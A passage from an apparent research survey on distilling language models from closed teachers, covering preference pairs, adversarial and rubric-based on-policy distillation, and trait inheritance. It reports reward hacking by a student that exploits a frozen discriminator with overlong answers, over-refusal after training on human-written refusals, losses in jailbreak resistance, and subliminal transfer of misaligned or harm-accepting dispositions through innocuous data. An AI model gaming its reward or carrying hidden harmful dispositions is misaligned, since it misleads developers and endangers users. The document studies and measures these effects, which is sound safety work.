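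In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's preference data but kept its prompts and 8B student. They took every chosen response from Qwen2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen2.5 1.5B, without using a judge to compare them. The student's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's original pairs raised it to 63.0, but the original recipe used much larger models and about $10,000 worth of ratings from GPT-4o.

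Here, which model wrote a response was a good guide to its quality. When GPT-4o compared the two Qwen models' responses, its choice matched the size-based label 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average of 62.9. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that Ai2 later used size-based labels for half of Olmo 3's preference pairs and a language model judge for the other half.

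Training on stronger models' responses sometimes made the student worse. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairs of seven Qwen models, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. Only two pairs left the student below its starting score, and both used chosen responses from the 72B model and rejected responses from the 32B or 14B model. During training, the student became less likely to write either response. The researchers suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

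For other combinations, performance rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses matched the student's own level, raising their quality further mattered little. This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who used the same student and found that better chosen responses helped most. Their poorer chosen responses may have been below the student's level, where Geng and colleagues also saw smaller gains. But the two teams used different judges and responses, so the published results cannot confirm this.

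### Helpfulness can rise while safety falls

Geng and colleagues measured capability and safety on the same trained students, which *More is Less* did not. Higher is better in every column:

| Pairs used to train Tülu 3 8B | Capability | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
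| Tülu 3's original pairs | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |

The more the pairs improved capability, the less the student resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Refusals of plainly unsafe requests hardly changed. A developer who looked only at capability would choose the Qwen2.5 3B pairs, which reduced jailbreak resistance the most.

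For those pairs, the label probably favoured the less safe response. Qwen2.5 3B is more capable than the 1.5B model but resists jailbreaks less well, scoring 57.6 against 71.1. Always preferring the 3B model's responses can therefore teach the student to be more capable but easier to jailbreak. This explanation does not work for the Llama pairs, because the 3B Llama resists jailbreaks better than the 1B one. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all the sets share, contain too few useful examples of safe behaviour.

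Using a quality judge did not prevent the decline either. None of GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3's original pairs measured safety, so a label can measure quality well without measuring the property a developer cares about. In *More is Less*, by contrast, the reward model picked the safer response.

In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the student generates four responses to each prompt, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores them using separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. For safety prompts, the report keeps a pair only if the best response scores above 3 out of 5 and beats the worst by at least one point. This removes prompts on which the student never gave a safe answer or always gave equally safe ones.

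The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives another reason to use the student's own refusals. The developers found that the student assigned very low probability to human-written refusals. Training towards them made the student refuse too often and lose other skills, while training towards refusals it had written itself avoided both problems.

A stronger model can also edit the student's response instead of writing its own. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), the edited version becomes the chosen response. The two versions are much more alike than separate answers from two models, so the student has fewer incidental differences to learn. This works with a closed model because it requires only the edited text.

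Using the student's own responses does not guarantee safety. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that a Brazilian Portuguese model with a billion parameters reached almost perfect accuracy on the training data after DPO on preference pairs that included these responses. However, the responses it generated to harmful requests did not change, even for prompts it had trained on.

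## Can a student learn from its own attempts when the teacher returns only text?

Preference training usually relies on responses that the student wrote before training began. On-policy distillation collects new responses from the student throughout training and has the teacher grade them. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. It compares on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of the novice's own moves, from "blunder" to "brilliant".

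With the teacher's probabilities, the grade for each token is

$$r_t=\log\pi_b(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A token's grade is negative when the student gives it a higher probability than the teacher does. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that maximising the expected grade minimises the reverse KL at each token. In a toy experiment, *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that even grades computed from exact probabilities gave an unstable signal where the teacher was uncertain.

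This method requires the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student wrote, which text-only access doesn't provide. A closed teacher can still answer the same prompt and comment on the student's answer. Since late 2025, researchers have built training signals from both the teacher's answers and its comments.

### Generative adversarial distillation

Ye and colleagues introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD) in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. In GAD, the student produces the samples and the teacher's responses are the real data.

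The team collected one GPT-5-Chat response to each of about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real chatbot conversations. Training starts with a warm-up of one pass through this data. The student goes through SFT on the teacher's responses. Meanwhile the discriminator, a copy of the student with an extra output that gives one number per response, learns to score the teacher's response $y_T$ above the student's response $y_S$:

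$$\mathcal{L}_D=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y_S)\big)\big]$$

Developers use the same loss to train reward models on human preferences, but here the teacher's response always wins.

In each of two more passes, the student writes eight new responses to each prompt, the discriminator scores them, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The discriminator then trains on the teacher's response paired with each of the eight, so that it keeps up as the student changes.

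### Why the score can replace the missing probabilities

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best possible score is

$$D^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_b(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. To see why, take two responses $y$ and $y'$. The teacher writes $y$ and the student $y'$ with probability $\pi_b(y)\,\pi_\theta(y')$, and the reverse happens with probability $\pi_b(y')\,\pi_\theta(y)$. The loss on this pair is lowest when the difference between the two scores equals the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. The formula for $D^*$ meets that condition for every pair at once.

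Now use $D^*$ as the reward and hold it fixed while the student takes one step. The policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D^*(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=-\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_b)$$

The constant $c(x)$ drops out because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the student's own responses. The step therefore lowers the reverse KL without computing any teacher probabilities. GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which changes how much each prompt counts.

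Suppose the teacher gives answer A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, while the student gives each with probability 0.5. The ideal discriminator scores A higher than B by $\log 9$, about 2.2, so training moves the student towards A. When the student's probability for A also reaches 0.9, the two scores are equal and training no longer favours either answer. If it overshoots to 0.95, the difference becomes −0.75 and training moves it back towards 0.9.

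The correction works only if the discriminator keeps learning. A discriminator frozen at the start would always score A 2.2 higher than B, and the student would end up never answering B. Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator for two passes on the output of a student that had finished its warm-up, then froze it. After about 300 steps, the new student was exploiting the reward with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, several times as long as a typical teacher response. They saw no reward hacking when the discriminator kept training.

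### How far GAD is from the ideal

The proof allows the discriminator to be any function and assumes that it has reached its optimum. GAD's discriminator is a language model that gets a brief update between changes to the student. If it were close to the optimum, replacing its loss with the standard classification loss should make little difference, since that loss has the same optimum up to a constant that GRPO removes. The switch lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's score on LMSYS prompts from 48.9 to 47.9. A larger discriminator, which should come closer to the optimum, lowered it to 47.8.

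The ideal also requires enough samples. GAD has one teacher response per prompt, so the discriminator has to learn from other prompts which features are typical of the teacher. It trains on the same teacher responses on every pass and may memorise some of them.

Overlap is the hardest requirement to meet, for the same reason that classifiers estimate importance weights poorly. In a GAD run by Ma and colleagues, the discriminator picked out the teacher's response 89% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if the student imitated the teacher perfectly. Unless memorisation explains this result, the total variation distance between student and teacher averaged at least 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

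The warm-up is partly meant to create overlap. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full warm-up, 49.7 without initial SFT, and 49.0 without the discriminator warm-up, which is about the same as SFT alone.

### What GAD achieved with GPT-5-Chat as teacher

GPT-4o judged the results. It rated each student's answer and a reference answer of its own from 1 to 10, and the score is the student's share of the total, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. These are the scores on 500 held-out LMSYS prompts, where GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 with answers averaging 329 tokens:

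| Student | Before | After SFT | After GAD | Tokens per answer after GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 395 |

The scale compresses differences, so if the reference answer gets 8 out of 10, the step from 49.2 to 50.8 is worth about half a point. GAD's advantage was clearer on prompts from other sources. On Dolly, a set of instructions written by people, SFT lowered the scores of all three Qwen students while GAD raised them. Human annotators also preferred GAD's answers to those of the SFT or original model more than half the time in almost every comparison, and they preferred the alternative less than 30% of the time.

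The students' answers were about as long as the teacher's after SFT but 13% to 33% longer after GAD, which complicates these results. So the GAD students had not matched the teacher's distribution, even on a feature that is among the easiest for a discriminator to detect. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail when scoring, which may favour longer answers and could help explain how the 14B student outscored the teacher it was imitating. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which checkpoint to report. None of their benchmarks checked facts against known answers, so they cannot rule out that the students learned the teacher's style but little of its knowledge, as Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 with students of ChatGPT.

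Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with two of the students and three open-weight judges. The scores are averages over four sets of prompts, and the last column is for their own method:

| Student | Judge | Before | SFT | GAD | Persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
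| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

GAD's gain over SFT held up under every judge for Llama, but for Qwen it ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points depending on the judge. The GPT-4o result for Qwen therefore partly reflects GPT-4o's own preferences.

### Persistent negatives

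GAD's discriminator trains only on the student's current responses. If the student stops making a mistake for a few steps, the discriminator gets no new examples of it and may no longer penalise the mistake when it returns. Ma and colleagues therefore keep the 4,096 most recent comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from them. The student still trains only on new responses.

The discriminator now compares the teacher with a mixture of the current student and its recent past, so its ideal score no longer gives the exact reverse KL step. In the two-answer example, suppose the student has just reached the teacher's 0.9 for A, but the stored responses contain A only 80% of the time. The mixture then contains A 85% of the time, and the discriminator still scores A about 0.46 higher than the other answer, so the student briefly overshoots. The store covers only about 16 steps, so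 the stored responses soon catch up with the student and the bias fades.

Ma and colleagues prove that the stored comparisons make the reward more accurate if they reduce its variance by more than they add in squared bias. They assume this condition rather than derive it from the method. The experiments modestly support the method. Across two students, three judges and four sets of prompts, the method beat GAD in all 24 comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average. In the run they examined most closely, GAD's discriminator did worse than chance on new responses in 6 of 748 checks, and the new method's discriminator did so once. When this happens, the reward tends to be higher for the responses that least resemble the teacher's.

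### SODA replaces the discriminator with DPO

SODA simplifies the procedure by collecting the student's responses only once. Before any training, the student answers every prompt, which takes under 30 minutes on four GPUs. It then trains on the teacher's text with SFT, followed by one pass of DPO that always uses the teacher's response as chosen and the original student's as rejected. Chen and colleagues call this "semi on-policy" because the rejected responses come from the student but soon go out of date as it trains.

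SODA scored 51.5 on the LMSYS prompts with Qwen2.5-7B and 51.8 with Llama 3.1 8B. It matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and benchmark, by 0.9 points on average. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper, where the students sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.8. SODA's students always chose the most likely token, and their warm-up had three passes of SFT instead of one. With the 7B student on eight H100 GPUs, Chen and colleagues measured about 4 hours of training for SODA and 40 for GAD, and SODA used 27% less memory per GPU. These savings are much larger than the differences in sampling and warm-up could explain.

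Once SFT has brought the student to the teacher's distribution, the optimum of DPO against the student's old responses lies well past the teacher. In the two-answer example with $\beta=0.1$, reaching that optimum would multiply the odds of A by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. Chen and colleagues expect SODA to bring the student close to the teacher's distribution, but only the short training run keeps the student from going as far as the optimum.

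One of SODA's experiments suggests that overshooting the teacher contributes to its scores. Pan and colleagues' analysis of DPO implies that replacing the rejected responses with new ones partway through training should keep the student closer to the teacher. The 3B Qwen student scored 49.2 without replacement, 48.5 with replacement at step 100, and 47.8 with replacement at step 200, close to the 47.5 from SFT. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the newer responses being too good to serve as bad examples. Llama 3.1 8B also ended up slightly above the teacher on all four benchmarks, which is consistent with overshooting.

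The student's own mistakes were more useful as rejected responses than bad text from other models. Using rejected responses from a model of another family led to scores about a point lower, and using deliberately poor ones from GPT-4o-mini led to scores 1.5 to 2.2 points lower. The method also depends on the teacher's answer almost always being better than the student's. Chen and colleagues expect this to hold less reliably for students with around 72 billion parameters or more.

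### Rubrics written by the teacher

GAD and SODA use only answers that the teacher wrote in advance. In rubric-based distillation, the teacher also assesses the student's work. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the teacher writes four answers to a problem and the student writes eight. The teacher reads all twelve and draws up 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. It then checks each of the student's answers against the criteria without seeing the reference answers. The reward for an answer is the weighted share of criteria it meets, and GRPO uses these rewards to train the student.

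In one problem, the task is to find when $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the first three terms factor into $n(n+1)(n+2)$, which is always even, so the whole expression is odd. In one attempt, the student found the factorisation but did not prove the general point, and met criteria worth 17 of 22 points. In another, it made up a derivation and guessed 337, earning 5 points for stating a final answer. When the teacher instead gave each attempt a single overall score, the scores were 0.70 and 0.55, a much smaller difference.

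With GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student, training with rubrics raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved from 24.2% to 65.0%. Using a single overall score from the teacher instead brought the student to 62.5%, so most of the gain does not depend on rubrics. GAD reached only 27.5%. Hong and colleagues suspect that the student's maths was so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator could separate them easily and gave all the attempts similar scores. But GAD also gained just 0.2 points when the student started at 70.4% with its reasoning mode on, so the initial gap may not be the whole reason. Another possible reason is that a discriminator rewards text that looks like the teacher's, so it can give a high score to a wrong proof that resembles a right one.

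The more surprising result comes from an open-weight teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which allowed a comparison with methods that use probabilities. These are the averages on four maths competitions, where the teacher scored 56.5:

| Training method | What it uses | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.6 |
| SFT | Text | 17.3 |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities | 32.8 |
| On-policy distillation with an amplified reward | Probabilities | 35.3 |
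| Rubrics | Text | 45.9 |

Rubrics do better here because they reward something different, not because they recover the teacher's hidden probabilities. When Hong and colleagues compared correct answers with incorrect ones, the correct answer had the higher rubric reward in 90% of comparisons but the higher teacher probability in only 35%, which is worse than guessing. The 35% figure probably understates how well the teacher's probabilities identify correct answers, because the pool included answers from two groups of students. Students trained with rubrics were more accurate and less like the teacher than students trained to raise the teacher's probability. Comparisons between the two groups would lower the figure even if the teacher's probabilities were a fair guide within each group.

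The student's score depended heavily on the number of reference answers. With one teacher answer per problem instead of four, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 65.0% to 47.1%, well below the 62.3% it reached when the teacher wrote rubrics from the student's attempts alone. A rubric based on one solution can penalise other valid ones. Hong and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of attempts satisfied the rubric without solving the problem, for example by stuffing answers with keywords. Every rubric included a heavily weighted criterion about the final answer, and such a criterion is harder to write for open-ended conversation.

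### EvoOPD turns comments into token penalties

A rubric still gives one number for the whole response. *EvoOPD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher's comments to adjust the reward for individual tokens. The student attempts each problem eight times, and a program checks the answers. For each wrong attempt, Gemini 3.6 Flash identifies the passage where the reasoning went wrong and writes a hint that doesn't reveal the answer.

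The student then rereads its own attempt with the hint in its instructions. For each token in the faulty passage, the method computes

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\text{hint},y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the hint makes the student noticeably less likely to write that token, training penalises the token more heavily. The adjusted advantage is

$$\tilde A_t=A+\frac{|A|}{6}\,\mathrm{clip}(\delta_t,-3,3)$$

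If two of eight attempts succeed, each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25, because EvoOPD subtracts the mean reward without rescaling. Within a failed attempt, a token with $\delta_t=-1.5$ gets an advantage of about −0.31, and no token gets less than −0.375. This cap on the penalty also limits the damage from a wrong hint. Both probabilities in $\delta_t$ come from the student, so EvoOPD works without the teacher's probabilities.

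EvoOPD also revises its instructions to the teacher. Gemini proposes a change before training and at eight later points, and the method adopts each change only if the resulting hints help the current student fix more of its mistakes on a separate set of problems.

Zhu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 students and included rubric-based distillation as a baseline. The scores are averages over six maths competitions and five coding benchmarks:

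| Student and task | Before | SFT | RL on correctness | Rubrics | EvoOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, maths | 7.8 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 22.6 | 25.0 |
| 4B, maths | 16.5 | 16.5 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 40.4 |
| 8B, maths | 16.4 | 16.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 46.9 |
| 1.7B, code | 34.0 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 34.6 | 37.4 |
| 4B, code | 44.0 | 43.9 | 46.0 | 45.6 | 47.5 |
| 8B, code | 48.3 | 48.3 | 51.9 | 49.1 | 53.3 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher, beat rubrics on code at every student size. Where a program can test the answer, a closed teacher's assessment may add little. EvoOPD has an advantage over rubrics on such tasks because it also uses the program's test results. Its hints also help, since removing them and changing nothing else lowered the smallest student's maths average from 25.0 to 16.5. Using the hints only to locate the error, with a fixed penalty, gave 21.4. These results come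 from one teacher, one family of students and one random seed.

Other methods use closed teachers' comments more directly. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers one that trains on verbal scores from the teacher. In Hong and colleagues' tests, this method came close to the single-score baseline. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), the teacher edits the steps a student takes on the web but keeps the student's phrasing, so the student learns the better decision without also having to learn a new style.

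### Cost and stability

| Method | Text needed from the teacher | What the student's training signal approximates | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | One answer per prompt, in advance | Density ratio of teacher to current student | 30 hours on 16 H100s (14B student) |
| Persistent negatives | Same as GAD | Density ratio of teacher to current and recent student | Same discriminator training as GAD |
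| SODA | Same as GAD | Density ratio of teacher to original student, exaggerated | 4 hours on 8 H100s (7B student) |
| Rubrics | Four answers per prompt, then criteria and verdicts during training | The teacher's judgement of quality | About $1,500 in API fees |
| EvoOPD | Hints during training | Correctness, with extra penalties where the teacher finds errors | 187 million teacher tokens (1.7B student, maths) |

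The first three methods can reuse an old dataset. Ye and colleagues published their GPT-5-Chat responses, and both later teams trained on them without calling the model again. Rubrics and EvoOPD need a working API throughout training, so a model update could change the reward midway. Hong and colleagues called their teacher through the alias `GPT-5.2-chat-latest`, which does not identify a fixed version.

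Opinions differ on GAD's stability. Chen and colleagues describe adversarial training as fragile, while Ye and colleagues report stable runs over thousands of steps. Ma and colleagues recorded occasional failures, which suggests that GAD is usable but needs care, particularly in keeping the student and discriminator evenly matched. SODA avoids that problem because it has no discriminator.

### Nobody measured safety

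None of the papers on GAD, persistent negatives, SODA, rubrics or EvoOPD reports an attack success rate or how often the student refuses harmful requests. The first three used general chat prompts and judges that scored answers on helpfulness and detail. EvoOPD covers only maths and code. Hong and colleagues included medical questions and warn that a student could pick up a teacher's biases through the rubrics, but they did not test for this.

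There is reason to check whether GAD, persistent negatives and SODA make students less safe, because all three begin with SFT on a closed model's text. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used the same kind of training, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher, to try to make students safer. Instead, the jailbreak success rate rose from 5.0% to 19.7% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.6% for Qwen3-8B. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that even distillation on ordinary, harmless instructions raised attack success rates for all three of its students on most benchmarks.

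Another concern is that SODA always ranks the teacher's response above the student's own, and pairs ranked this way did badly in *More is Less*. That experiment used safety prompts, so its results may not carry over to SODA's general chat data, but the student can still use the same shortcut of lowering the loss by sounding like the teacher.

GAD might do better, since its discriminator keeps changing as the student picks up the teacher's style. But it can reward refusals only if the training data includes prompts that the teacher refuses. It also gives one score to the whole response, while a refusal often depends on the first few words. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains with token probabilities, found the clearest gains against attacks that target those early tokens. A text-only method could get feedback on specific parts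 of a response by asking the teacher where a harmful answer went wrong, as EvoOPD does for maths, but only if the teacher doesn't refuse to comment on harmful text.

The effect could be measured without the teacher's probabilities. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) studied distillation that does use those probabilities. It tracked how often students refused harmful and benign requests during training, and used a GPT model to classify each response as an answer or a refusal. The same test would work on a student trained with GAD or SODA. Including benign requests would show whether the student had become safer or was just refusing more requests of every kind.

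## Which of the teacher's traits does the student inherit?

Researchers need to know a teacher's traits before they can test whether a student inherits them. In the experiments below, they gave a model a particular disposition, had it write text on other subjects, and trained a student on that text. The student often acquired the disposition, even when the text never mentioned it. In the first experiments, this depended on the student starting from the same weights as the teacher, which a small open model trained on text from GPT or Claude rarely does. Later experiments also found transfer between different models, though less regularly.

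### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues named the effect subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known experiment, a system prompt tells the teacher to love owls, and the teacher then continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers discard any reply containing anything but numbers. They then fine-tune the student, a copy of the original model, on the rest, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before fine-tuning. Students also picked up misaligned behaviour from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code and step-by-step reasoning.

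A student with a different base model did not learn the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher's weights have since moved by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by $J\Delta_T$. With a squared-error loss, one training step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by

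$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta_T^{\top}\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The last expression is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. The student's weights therefore move at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about, unless the teacher's outputs on those prompts have not changed. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the two models have the same $J$ only because they start from the same weights.

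Suppose a toy model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its number output is $a+b$, and its preference for owls increases with $b$ alone. Raising the teacher's $b$ by 1 raises its number output by 1. If a student with the same starting weights takes a step of size 0.5 towards this output, both its $a$ and $b$ rise by 0.5, which strengthens its preference for owls. If the student's number output were $a-b$ instead, the same step would lower $b$ by 0.5 and weaken that preference.

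The theorem covers only one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats it as a local result near the shared starting point, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theorem gives no guarantee over many steps.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a more specific mechanism in language models. A system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activations roughly along one direction, called a steering vector. A student trained on numbers written under that prompt learns a similar shift, and undoing the shift removed more than half of the new behaviour. The effect of such a direction on number sequences differs between models. When the researchers steered OLMo 3 along its own trait directions, it became worse at predicting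 numbers that Qwen2.5 had written with the same traits.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The add-on's rank sets its size. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. Training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves raised this to 50.4% at rank 32 but only 22.0% at rank 256. When they tested the rank-32 student without the system prompt used in its training, the figure fell to 12.9%. Across the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

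The effect is probably not just an artefact of LoRA. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained only the student's embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors, and produced subliminal learning even in models that had shown none with the usual method. The numbers can therefore contain the trait even when one training method fails to pass it on.

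Students can also inherit a teacher's focus on a subject without its attitude to that subject. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. Asked which animal they loved, students named a cat in 42% of answers if their teacher loved cats and 39% if it hated them, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. Researchers therefore need teachers with opposite dispositions in safety experiments to distinguish an inherited preference from a heightened interest in the subject.

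### Imprinting: different students, ordinary questions

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used such opposite teachers in a setting much closer to ordinary distillation. They trained harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions of Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B on 22 short scenarios, each with two possible endings. One scenario begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed. During training, Tang and Yen also pushed the model's activations towards the opposite ending, so that it had to learn the intended one despite the disturbance.

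The teachers were tested on ManagerBench, which makes a model choose between an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The harm-avoidance score is the share of scenarios in which the model avoids the harm. The original Qwen3-32B scored 50.6%, the harm-accepting version 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version 56.3%. The Mistral teachers scored 36.8%, 21.2% and 48.0%, in the same order.

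The teachers then answered science and maths questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of a teacher had answered correctly, which left 6,943 for the Qwen teachers, and used one correct answer from each version. The datasets from one family of teachers therefore contained the same questions and no wrong answers, harmful requests or refusals. Three students trained on each dataset with plain SFT. These are their harm-avoidance scores in per cent:

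| Teacher family | Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
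| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

The gap is the student's score with the harm-avoiding teacher minus its score with the harm-accepting one. The figures of 27.7 and 23.5 are each the largest from three training runs. The averages were 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 for Granite. The two Qwen teachers were 31.4 points apart, so Qwen2.5-7B reproduced roughly three quarters of the difference and Granite roughly three fifths.

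Granite is the cleanest evidence of transfer between model families. Qwen2.5-7B has a different base model from Qwen3-32B, but the same company developed both and their vocabularies are almost identical. Granite comes from IBM and has a different tokeniser. But Granite showed essentially no gap with the Mistral teachers, which were 26.8 points apart. Tang and Yen did not isolate the reason, so nobody can yet predict which pairs of teacher and student will show the effect.

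A developer who tested a student only before and after training could easily miss this kind of inheritance. Training on the harm-accepting Qwen teacher's answers made Granite and Ministral slightly more harm-avoiding. The teacher's influence is visible only when compared with that of the original Qwen teacher, whose answers to the same questions raised harm avoidance much more.

Part of the shift was general caution. In ManagerBench scenarios that put only property at risk, the sensible choice is to pursue the goal. Granite did so in 92.7% of these scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 81.7% after learning from the harm-avoiding one.

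On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether a model complies with harmful requests, the teacher's disposition had no consistent effect on the students. The teachers themselves barely differed on these tests, so the students had almost no difference to inherit. The harm-accepting Qwen teacher, for example, complied with 5.5% of HarmBench requests and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0%. A refusal benchmark can therefore miss a change in how a model weighs harm against other goals.

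### Which tokens carry the disposition?

Schrodi and colleagues had traced subliminal learning in number sequences to a small set of divergence tokens, where teachers with different traits would continue the sequence differently. Tang and Yen looked for these tokens in the science answers by giving both Qwen teachers the same text up to each position and recording each teacher's most likely next token. They counted a token as a divergence token if it was the top prediction of the teacher that wrote the answer but not of the other teacher.

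Only about 2% of positions met this condition, and the tokens look harmless. The most frequent are punctuation, formatting marks and words such as "the" and "with". A list of suspicious words would not find them, because the same word may be a divergence token only in some contexts. In the harm-accepting teacher's answers, for example, "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences.

Tang and Yen then trained new students on the same answers but left the divergence tokens out of the loss. As a check, they trained others with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out.

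| Tokens left out of the loss | Gap for Qwen2.5-7B | Gap for Granite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Leaving out the divergence tokens cut the gap by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B, to 19.6, and by 59% for Granite, to 9.5, without a significant loss of accuracy on held-out questions. The evidence is stronger for Granite. Ordinary Qwen2.5-7B students retrained with other random seeds had gaps as low as 18.7, so a drop to 19.6 is within the normal variation between runs. For Granite, the lowest gap in the ordinary runs was 16.7, well above 9.5.

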